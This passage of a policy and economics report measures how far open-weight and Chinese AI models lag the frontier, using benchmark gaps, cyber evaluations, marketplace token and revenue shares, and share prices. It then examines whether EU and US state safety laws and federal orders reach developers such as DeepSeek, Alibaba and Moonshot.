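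Epoch's comparisons show that the time needed to gain a similar number of points can vary widely. It compared the 7-point gap of October 2025 to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than four months apart. It compared the 8-point gap of May 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, more than twice as long.

Scores can also shift because Epoch recalculates the index as new results come in. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was nearly 6 points in the October 2025 data but less than 3 points in the May 2026 data. A gap from one edition therefore can't be compared directly with a gap from another.

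A customer can't learn from either measure how much less work a follower's model can do. One way to estimate this is to compare time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. The commentator scaling01 estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that time horizons in software engineering double about every four months. At that rate, a follower four months behind could handle tasks half as long as the leader's, and one eight months behind could handle tasks a quarter as long.

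### Public benchmarks flatter followers

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so copies may end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer may keep adjusting its model until the public score goes up. Private benchmarks keep their questions secret to prevent this. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers tune more aggressively for the public ones.

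In May 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. The public benchmarks therefore understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

These figures come from about 110 separate timings. Each is the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold, usually set at every 5 percentage points, and an open-weight model passing the same threshold. For example, o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, so each of those timings is about 4.3 months. Up to May 2026, the gap on both public and private tests was smallest around the release of R1, which made catch-up famous, and it grew afterwards.

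Some of the private gap may come from how testers run the models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use an outside hosting company that promises not to store data and runs the open weights itself. If the host sets up the model badly, the model scores lower and looks further behind than it is. Such faults can be hard to detect.

Two of the private tests may also favour the leaders. OpenAI has had access to problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and questions from ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have passed through closed developers' interfaces. This exposure could raise closed models' scores and so lengthen the measured lag. The estimate of 8 to 10 months may still be too low for everyday work, because large closed developers get more feedback from business customers and probably care less about benchmark scores,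 though this is speculation.

SPAR (2026), a research project that compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent results, found that developers' own scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. This bias largely cancels out if the leader and the follower both report their own scores, but comparing a follower's self-reported score with an independent score for the leader can hide a real gap.

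A model can also do poorly on unfamiliar tasks even if its developer reports its scores honestly. gleech, in *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, suggests that Chinese models may generalise less well to such tasks. Distillation might also cause a follower's benchmark scores to exceed its general ability.

### Kimi K3 and the choice of task

Kimi K3 came closer to catching up than any earlier follower. Moonshot announced it seven days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 days after Fable 5 and 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8. The commentator scaling01 does not think K3 had caught up with the American frontier, although its benchmark results, taken at face value, suggested that it had.

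Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has also published estimates that sound close to parity. Its first *State of Open Source AI* report put the performance gap between open models and the top closed systems at "just 3%". The updated report, which NeuronFeed summarised in September 2026, gave K3 a score of 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 61 for the leader, Claude Opus 5. This 4-point gap was the smallest the report had recorded, but it is still nearly 7% of Opus 5's score.

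A single average hides big differences between tasks. K3 topped the frontend coding leaderboard but trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on expert-graded professional work, according to NeuronFeed. Elo ratings predict how often one side beats another. On the usual scale, a 92-point lead means that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time and K3's about 37%.

The leaders were also ahead on longer tasks. Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, gives results from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on multi-step computer tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9%. The open model failed 32.1% of the time, nearly twice as often as GPT-5.5. Someone who has to check and repair failed work might care more about that ratio than about the 15.5-point gap.

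Even the direction of the trend depends on the task. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a company blog post, calculated the lag separately for 18 Artificial Analysis metrics. The average stayed almost flat at just under five months, but the coding lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others rose moderately. SPAR found that the gap between American and Chinese models varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

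Visual reasoning is one area where followers remain further back. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months, as of September 2026, on a benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture that uses 60 photos from three builds. That lag was substantial because the best score on the test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

### Cyber capabilities

Governments are particularly interested in models that can help with cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimated that these models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in this area. The institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

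The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from problems a technical novice could solve to ones that usually need an expert. AISI gave each model five attempts per task. At every level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The seven-month figure comes from simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it had fewer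 networks than short tasks. A model may also fail because it can't follow a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. It also ran them through outside hosts, so the caveat about hosting applies here too. It gave every model the same limit on how much text it could process, regardless of price. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Comparing models at equal spending might narrow the gap, at least on tasks where extra attempts help.

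The leaders made unusually large advances in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether followers would reproduce them. Later tests suggest the warning was sensible. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 on tasks that included writing working exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser. K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. CAISI had earlier judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

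On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cyber index, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, though the two organisations used different tests and different models. A model that far behind can still cause serious harm. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

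### What a steady lag leaves unexplained

The measurements support a qualified form of the second premise of the argument from catch-up. Followers are usually four to ten months behind, depending on the test, and have rarely matched the leaders on a broad index. This fits Stout's estimate that the lag is quarters rather than years. A steady lag means that followers are improving about as fast as the leaders.

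That pattern has several possible explanations besides the ease of following. Followers may have less money and fewer chips. The leaders may also be further ahead than the data suggest, if they hold back their best models. A safety rule that delayed followers by a few months could produce the same lag. The growth of the private-benchmark gap after January 2025 could also reflect either a barrier or faster progress by the leaders.

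Comparing followers that a rule covers with those it does not cover could separate these explanations. However, Epoch and AISI group models by whether their weights are public, and Epoch also groups them by country. Neither groups them by whether the rule covers them, so their averages cannot isolate its effect.

Not everyone can run the follower's model, even when the lag is short. Anyone can download K3, but running it takes at least eight servers, each with eight GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), according to NeuronFeed. The lag is longer for people with ordinary computers. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year.

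The lag is also a poor guide to who earns the money. In its first report, Mozilla estimated that open models handled roughly a third of real-world AI use but took only 4% of the revenue.

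## Market evidence: whether catch-up has cost the leaders customers and revenue

Entrenchment is a matter of market power, the ability to charge well above cost without losing so many customers that the high price becomes unprofitable. Customers' behaviour gives some indication of market power, which benchmarks can't measure. During 2026, software developers sent much more of their work to the followers' models, but the leaders' revenue kept growing quickly.

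### Token shares on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models from competing suppliers through a single account. It measures usage in tokens, the short pieces of text (roughly a word each) that models read and write. Taboga (2026), of Italy's central bank, the Banca d'Italia, estimated the share of this traffic that went to closed models from the American companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

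| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | The four companies' closed models (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' volume rose nearly fortyfold in eighteen months, but the whole marketplace grew about 109-fold, so their share fell. Their share had hardly changed a year after R1's release, which makes it hard to date the decline from R1. Nearly all of the fall came in the first half of 2026. Kimi K3 can explain little of it, since Moonshot announced K3 only four days before the last week measured began. Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai already held the top five places by weekly usage, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

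A leading lab's share of usage can fall without customers leaving. If a company sends a million tokens a day to Claude and then adds nine million a day of routine work on DeepSeek, Claude's share of its traffic drops to 10%, even though the company spends just as much on Claude as before. Much of the shift seems to follow this pattern. Axios describes businesses using cheap models for summaries, data extraction and customer service while keeping premium models for their hardest problems.

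### Whom OpenRouter leaves out

Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers and companies that build software with models, and they chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching between models.

OpenRouter's data leave out people who subscribe to chatbots such as ChatGPT and large companies that sign contracts directly with a leader, which makes the followers look more successful than they are. The data also leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers, which has the opposite effect. Nagle and Yue think the data probably overstate the open models' share on balance.

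A survey from about the same time fits that view. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, found in mid-2025 that closed models ran 87% of companies' workloads, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Closed models had about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter. The comparison is rough because workloads and tokens are different measures, and Menlo has an interest in the result. The leaders' 23% share in July 2026 is best read as their share among the customers who can most easily leave.

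### The price premium of closed models

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models had about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, and cost around six times as much as open models. (The study's average prices for that summer, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, give a ratio closer to eight.) Open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

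OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had far more usage than Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on science questions and coding and cost about a tenth as much. Nagle and Yue estimated that open models received 63% to 88% less usage than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. They calculated that customers worldwide could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better. That estimate depends on the assumptions that OpenRouter resembles the rest of the market and that customers care only about price and benchmark scores.

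The study could not establish why customers paid the premium. Possible reasons include switching costs, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models. Public benchmarks may also overstate the quality of open-weight models, in which case customers are paying partly for quality that the scores miss. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, found that closed models captured the high-value tasks, while open models captured high-volume, lower-value ones.

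GPT-5's price premium over DeepSeek-V3 doesn't prove that OpenAI has market power, because it may partly reflect a difference in running costs, which the leaders keep private. In September 2025, sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, and their competition pushed its price towards the cost of the computing. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5, so the premium also includes any extra profit margin that OpenAI could charge because no rival could host its model.

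Prices help to explain why a loss of tokens may cost much less in money. If the leaders have a share s of tokens and charge p times as much per token as everyone else, their share of spending is:

(s × p) ÷ (s × p + 1 − s)

With s = 0.8 and p = 6, this gives 96%, the revenue share that Nagle and Yue found for closed models. If the premium had stayed the same while token share fell to s = 0.23, the leaders would have kept 64% of spending. That would still be a real loss, because others' share would have risen from 4% to 36%.

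Vercel, whose gateway passes requests from finished applications to AI models, has data on actual spending. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 open-weight models processed 29% of the gateway's tokens and received under 4% of customers' spending. Anthropic received 61% of spending on 32% of tokens. In July, Vercel counted 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending for open-weight models. These shares imply that an open-weight token cost, on average, at most a tenth as much as a closed one in June and about a sixth as much in July. Customers may have begun to pay for better open-weight models as well as the cheapest ones.

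Vercel's data show that DeepSeek grew from under 1% of the gateway's tokens in April to second place in July, behind Anthropic. It took share mostly from Google in personal-assistant applications. By August, open models handled more than half of the text on the gateway, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

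### The leaders' revenue

AI revenue is easiest to see at OpenAI and Anthropic, since Google also has a huge advertising business. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two companies' combined run rate, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The quarterly figures below cover roughly the months in which the leaders' share of OpenRouter tokens fell.

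| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | about $4.7 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | about $11.5 billion |
| Third | $10 billion | $17 billion |

OpenAI's figures come from press reports collected in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. Anthropic's figures for the first two quarters are calculated from its third-quarter revenue and the growth rates in the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The two columns aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales.

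Growth this fast rules out a mass departure of paying customers, but nobody knows how much the leaders would have earned without close followers. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July, and the price of Claude Opus fell by 20% in September, according to TechCentral.ie. Pressure from followers could explain these cuts, but so could falling computing costs or rivalry among the leaders. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow".

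Anthropic also disclosed that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Open-weight models trail by four to ten months on most tests, so Anthropic earned most of its money from models that open-weight developers had only begun to match. A leader can therefore grow rich on a short lead, without a durable moat or a safety rule, as long as it keeps renewing that lead.

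Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about 47% in the third quarter, down from more than 140% in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Anthropic still reported a run rate of $81 billion in November (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). OpenAI's run rate stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on a Wall Street Journal report, gives that figure and attributes the stall to a disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. If so, OpenAI's own product caused the stall, regardless of what the followers were doing.

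Neither company's accounts look like those of a secure monopolist. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Anthropic lost $567 million, though its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some costs, was 15%. Losses can still be an investment in future market power. Anthropic's market value reached $1.8 trillion on its first day of trading in November, about 22 times its run rate, so its shareholders evidently expected large profits.

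### Kimi K3's price and its subscription pause

DeepSeek sold R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, about 1/27 of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview. Moonshot set Kimi K3's price much closer to the leaders'. Taboga collected the figures below, where the cost of a full test means the cost of running every evaluation in the Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of full test | Output tokens per second |
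|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 32.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 68.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 176.8 |

K3's output price was half of Sol's, but the full test cost only 29% less because K3 used so many tokens. It wrote about 130 million output tokens, against a median of about 63 million for other models. It was also less than half as fast as Sol. Taboga concludes that K3 was another credible supplier at roughly the existing price, which makes it a different kind of competitor from R1.

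Within days of the announcement, and before publishing the weights, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Demand for a near-frontier Chinese model was evidently strong, but a follower without enough servers may be unable to turn that demand into revenue. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue in June was around $300 million. Anthropic's run rate at the end of July was reportedly $65 billion, over two hundred times as much, although K3 scored only a few points below Anthropic's best model on the index.

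### Share prices after R1 and K3

If investors thought that catch-up would destroy the leaders' profits, shares in the leaders and their backers should have fallen when R1 and K3 appeared. Taboga compared closing prices on the first and last days of a short window for each model. The R1 window ran from 24 to 27 January 2025, several days after the release, because prices moved only once analysts had studied the model. The K3 window ran from 15 to 17 July 2026. Shares in Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet trade publicly, so he used futures (bets on a later share price) from cryptocurrency exchanges.

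| Asset | R1 window | K3 window |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI futures | not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | not available | −1.8% |
| Zhipu AI (maker of GLM) | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
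| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies took the largest losses. In January 2025, chip and equipment makers lost the most, because R1's low reported training cost suggested that the industry might need fewer chips. In July 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that compete with Moonshot, lost the most. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish strong open-weight models, barely moved. Taboga argues that this is because Alibaba and Tencent can earn money from AI through their cloud services, apps and existing customers, whereas Zhipu and MiniMax mostly sell the models themselves.

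MiniMax's shares may have moved further than Alibaba's simply because AI models are nearly all of MiniMax's business and a small part of Alibaba's. Bad news about models would have that effect even if Alibaba had no special protection.

Taboga does not claim that the releases caused these changes. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows, and the July window also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. This other news could have added to the falls or partly offset them, so the effect of a release could be smaller or larger than the observed fall. He also chose the windows using commentary about when prices had moved, which makes large movements likely. The windows differ in length too, with one trading day for R1 and two for K3.

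Subtracting the fall in the Nasdaq 100 from each share's fall leaves Nvidia down 14 percentage points in January 2025 but only 1.5 in July 2026, when Alphabet is left down 3.4. This crude adjustment removes the effect of news that affected every company, but not the effect of news about chips. A fuller event study would estimate how each share normally moves with the market and subtract that movement instead.

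*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) studied how yields on US government bonds, which reflect expectations about the whole economy, moved around many AI releases, and it ran a series of robustness checks. Yields fell relative to their trend around closed releases and moved differently around open ones. The study covers more events than Taboga's two windows but has a similar problem, since closed models also tend to be closer to the frontier and Chinese developers are more likely to publish weights. Bond yields are also a poor measure of how profits are divided between leaders and followers.

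### What protects the leaders without any rule

Taboga attributes the leaders' resilience to complementary assets. The most visible are the tools and services they bundle with their models. Customers of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, two programming assistants, buy a model together with software that feeds it files, runs its code and recovers from errors, as well as search tools, servers and support. A rival that publishes its model's weights gives customers only one part of this bundle.

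Switching costs come from everything a customer has built around a model, such as saved conversations, access permissions and tests tuned to the model's behavior. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Claude Code is so deeply embedded in companies' systems for testing and publishing software that a better model alone would not dislodge it. In Menlo's survey, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider.

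But OpenAI's share of the business market in the same survey fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. This could happen with few customers leaving, because total spending more than doubled in six months and much of the new money went to other vendors. Switching costs protect existing revenue better than they protect a company's share of a growing market. Customers can also decide to switch when the savings are large enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

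Moonshot lacked computing capacity in July. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, according to TechCentral.ie. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion, including looser commitments. Few followers could match that, but Anthropic owes most of it even if its sales disappoint. Anthropic also depends on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing while competing with their models. It warned investors that these companies might favour their own products, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The cloud companies therefore own some of the assets that protect the leaders, and could sell access to a follower's model instead.

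Contracts matter most to banks, hospitals and public bodies, which need a supplier that will document how it handles data, keep the data in a particular country and accept legal liability. A downloaded model comes with none of these commitments, and Chinese security laws add to customers' doubts about using a Chinese developer's own service. But an American cloud company can run the open weights on its own servers and sign the contract, so these requirements protect the leaders less against open-weight models than against a foreign closed service.

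The leaders also learn from data that nobody else has. Google has its index of the web, Anthropic has records of how businesses use Claude, and OpenAI has feedback from a huge number of consumers. Taboga considers it an open question how long this advantage will last, because that depends on how much of it rivals can recover through distillation.

Software companies faced a similar challenge when free open-source programs spread in the 1990s. Microsoft at first treated the free operating system Linux as a threat, but later sold it as part of its cloud service. Oracle, which sells databases, came to own MySQL, a popular free alternative. Profits survived overall but shifted towards companies that controlled distribution or customer relationships. The comparison is imperfect because open-weight models come from expensive corporate training runs rather than from volunteers. Still, these established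 firms kept their position against free substitutes without safety rules to help them.

### Why an effect of regulation would be hard to see

The leaders would have these advantages even without AI safety laws, so their survival can't show that a law protected them. Anyone measuring a rule's effect has to separate it from unrelated changes.

Those changes are large. On OpenRouter, OpenAI's share of business spending relative to Anthropic rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in the weeks after it released GPT-6. By early December it was back in the mid-30s, according to Freedom Bunker. If a new audit duty reduced the followers' market share by two percentage points, the loss could easily go unnoticed, because their share of spending on Vercel's gateway rose by about five points in a single month.

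Complementary assets can also hide a rule's effect. If hospitals already refuse to buy from a small follower because it can't offer the contracts they need, a safety rule that shuts it out of hospitals won't change its sales there. The rule might still matter later, by keeping the follower out after it had solved the contract problem. A rule could also strengthen a leader's complementary assets. The leader could use its compulsory audit report to reassure cautious customers, and an economist would probably attribute the extra sales to trust rather than to the rule.

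Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company also warned that tighter Western regulation could let rivals in less regulated regions grow faster. Anthropic's revenue might not show this harm if it were happening now, because strong distribution and loyal customers could keep revenue growing for years.

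Comparing covered with uncovered followers is also harder with market shares than with benchmark scores, because any share one company gains is lost by another. Suppose covered followers fall from 10% of spending to 8% after a rule takes effect, while uncovered followers rise from 10% to 11%. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated effect of three points, although the covered followers lost only two. One of those two points went to the uncovered followers and the other to the leaders. Only the point that went to the leaders could count as entrenchment, and only if they kept it.

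## Legal evidence: whom the rules bound, and when

The dates and texts of safety rules can show whether they could have affected a follower yet, although market data can't isolate their actual effect. When DeepSeek released R1, none of the Western rules below applied to anyone. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the EU had duties it could not yet enforce, and California had a law aimed at much richer companies.

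### What the rules require

The table covers one EU law, three American state laws and two voluntary federal arrangements. The terms of the state laws come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute; the final text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Rule | Start | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
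|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties 2 August 2025, fines 2 August 2026 | Any provider on the EU market | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Same dates | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | Also risk assessment, adversarial tests, incident reports, cybersecurity | Same |
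| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Like California's, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus a disclosure statement and a fee | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
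| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same as California | Like New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | Same as New York |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Models that pass a classified cyber benchmark | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | None |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Six American companies that signed | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | None |

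Providers of general-purpose models owed duties under the EU AI Act from August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them for another year (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now also evaluate models and restrict access to them. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in employment, to December 2027 or August 2028 (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026), but left the general-purpose duties on schedule.

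Publishing a model under an open licence can exempt its developer from some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. Every provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

The EU's maximum fine can take a larger share of revenue from small developers than from large ones. The limit is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the flat figure applies to developers with turnover below €500 million. A developer earning €100 million could be fined up to 15% of a year's revenue, compared with 3% for a leader earning €50 billion. The Commission may fine less than the maximum.

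The three state laws have similar two-tier structures. The lower tier covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the upper tier covers "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The lower tier's requirements are light. A developer must publish a short report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, which may go in the model documentation it already publishes. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

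Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The laws define these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In all three states the main fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that ignores its reporting duty risks little apart from claims by whistleblowers.

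New York and Illinois also bar large developers from deploying a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring approval before release, but neither statute gives the agency grounds to refuse a statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

### Whether the rules reach DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

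None of the four laws exempts foreign developers. Whether a law applies to a particular Chinese company depends on facts that the companies mostly keep private.

| Rule | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Moonshot | In practice | Latest information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unnamed Chinese companies received information requests | December 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations, with the tier depending on undisclosed revenue | Above 10^26 operations, in the upper tier | Above 10^26 operations, probably in the lower tier | No confirmed case | Statute of September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
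| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same | Not yet in force | Amendments signed in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Same | Not yet in force | Statute signed in July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | No, according to press reports | No, according to press reports | No, according to press reports | Voluntary | Order of June 2026, press reports of August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | Voluntary | Press reports of September 2026 |

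A common rule of thumb for the operations used in training is:

Operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A follower's model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the EU's line but less than a fifth of the American one. To cross 10^26 with the same data, the model would need about 560 billion parameters per token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, but very large models commonly use only a fraction of theirs for each token, so its total size isn't enough to tell whether it crossed 10^26. The EU's lower line is therefore much more likely to apply to an efficient follower.

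The companies also differ on the revenue test. Moonshot's recurring revenue was around $300 million a year in June 2026, well below the $500 million threshold. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud group, is far above it. DeepSeek would have to add the revenue of the hedge fund it grew out of if the same people still control both.

Publishing weights probably counts as deployment, since the state laws define "deploy" as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". But a state attorney general would have to sue a company in Hangzhou or Beijing and then collect any penalty. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, would be easier to pursue than Moonshot.

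The state duties also fall mainly on whoever trained the model. An American cloud company doesn't become a frontier developer just by hosting K3, and its customers can use the model even if Moonshot has filed nothing. The rules are less clear for a company that fine-tunes K3. The statutes count computing from the original training run together with any later modification by the developer, so a large American company might take on duties by adapting a big enough Chinese model. On that reading, the rules would burden some of the businesses that spread followers' models, which could help the leaders a little.

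The EU has gone furthest in practice. In late August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, sent its first information requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. According to the Mondaq article, the Office sent requests about safety and security to developers of some of the most advanced models, and other requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

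Arab 48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies, which the Commission did not name. It says the review of more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, which conflicts with the Mondaq account. So it is unclear whether any Chinese developer had to answer questions about safety, or only about copyright and data. The requests alone do not establish a violation. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

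Chinese developers had mostly not signed the EU's voluntary codes. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) found none of the Chinese model makers among about 190 signatories of a code on labelling AI-generated content, though the computer maker Lenovo had signed. That code is separate from the one for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. The legal duties behind both codes apply whether or not a company signs.

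Enforcement may also be slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's work. A small agency is likely to start with companies that have European offices and revenue it can fine, so the rule would burden the leaders more than the followers.

### The federal testing programme

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" for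 early use.

The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to those partners. The order does not require developers to take part, and Section 3(c) rules out using that part of the order to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing models. The order does not mention open weights.

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that industry figures and advisers such as David Sacks lobbied against it. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because leading developers could comply without delaying releases. He added that the order was meant for models with a large advance in cyber capabilities, like Claude Mythos, not for each new version.

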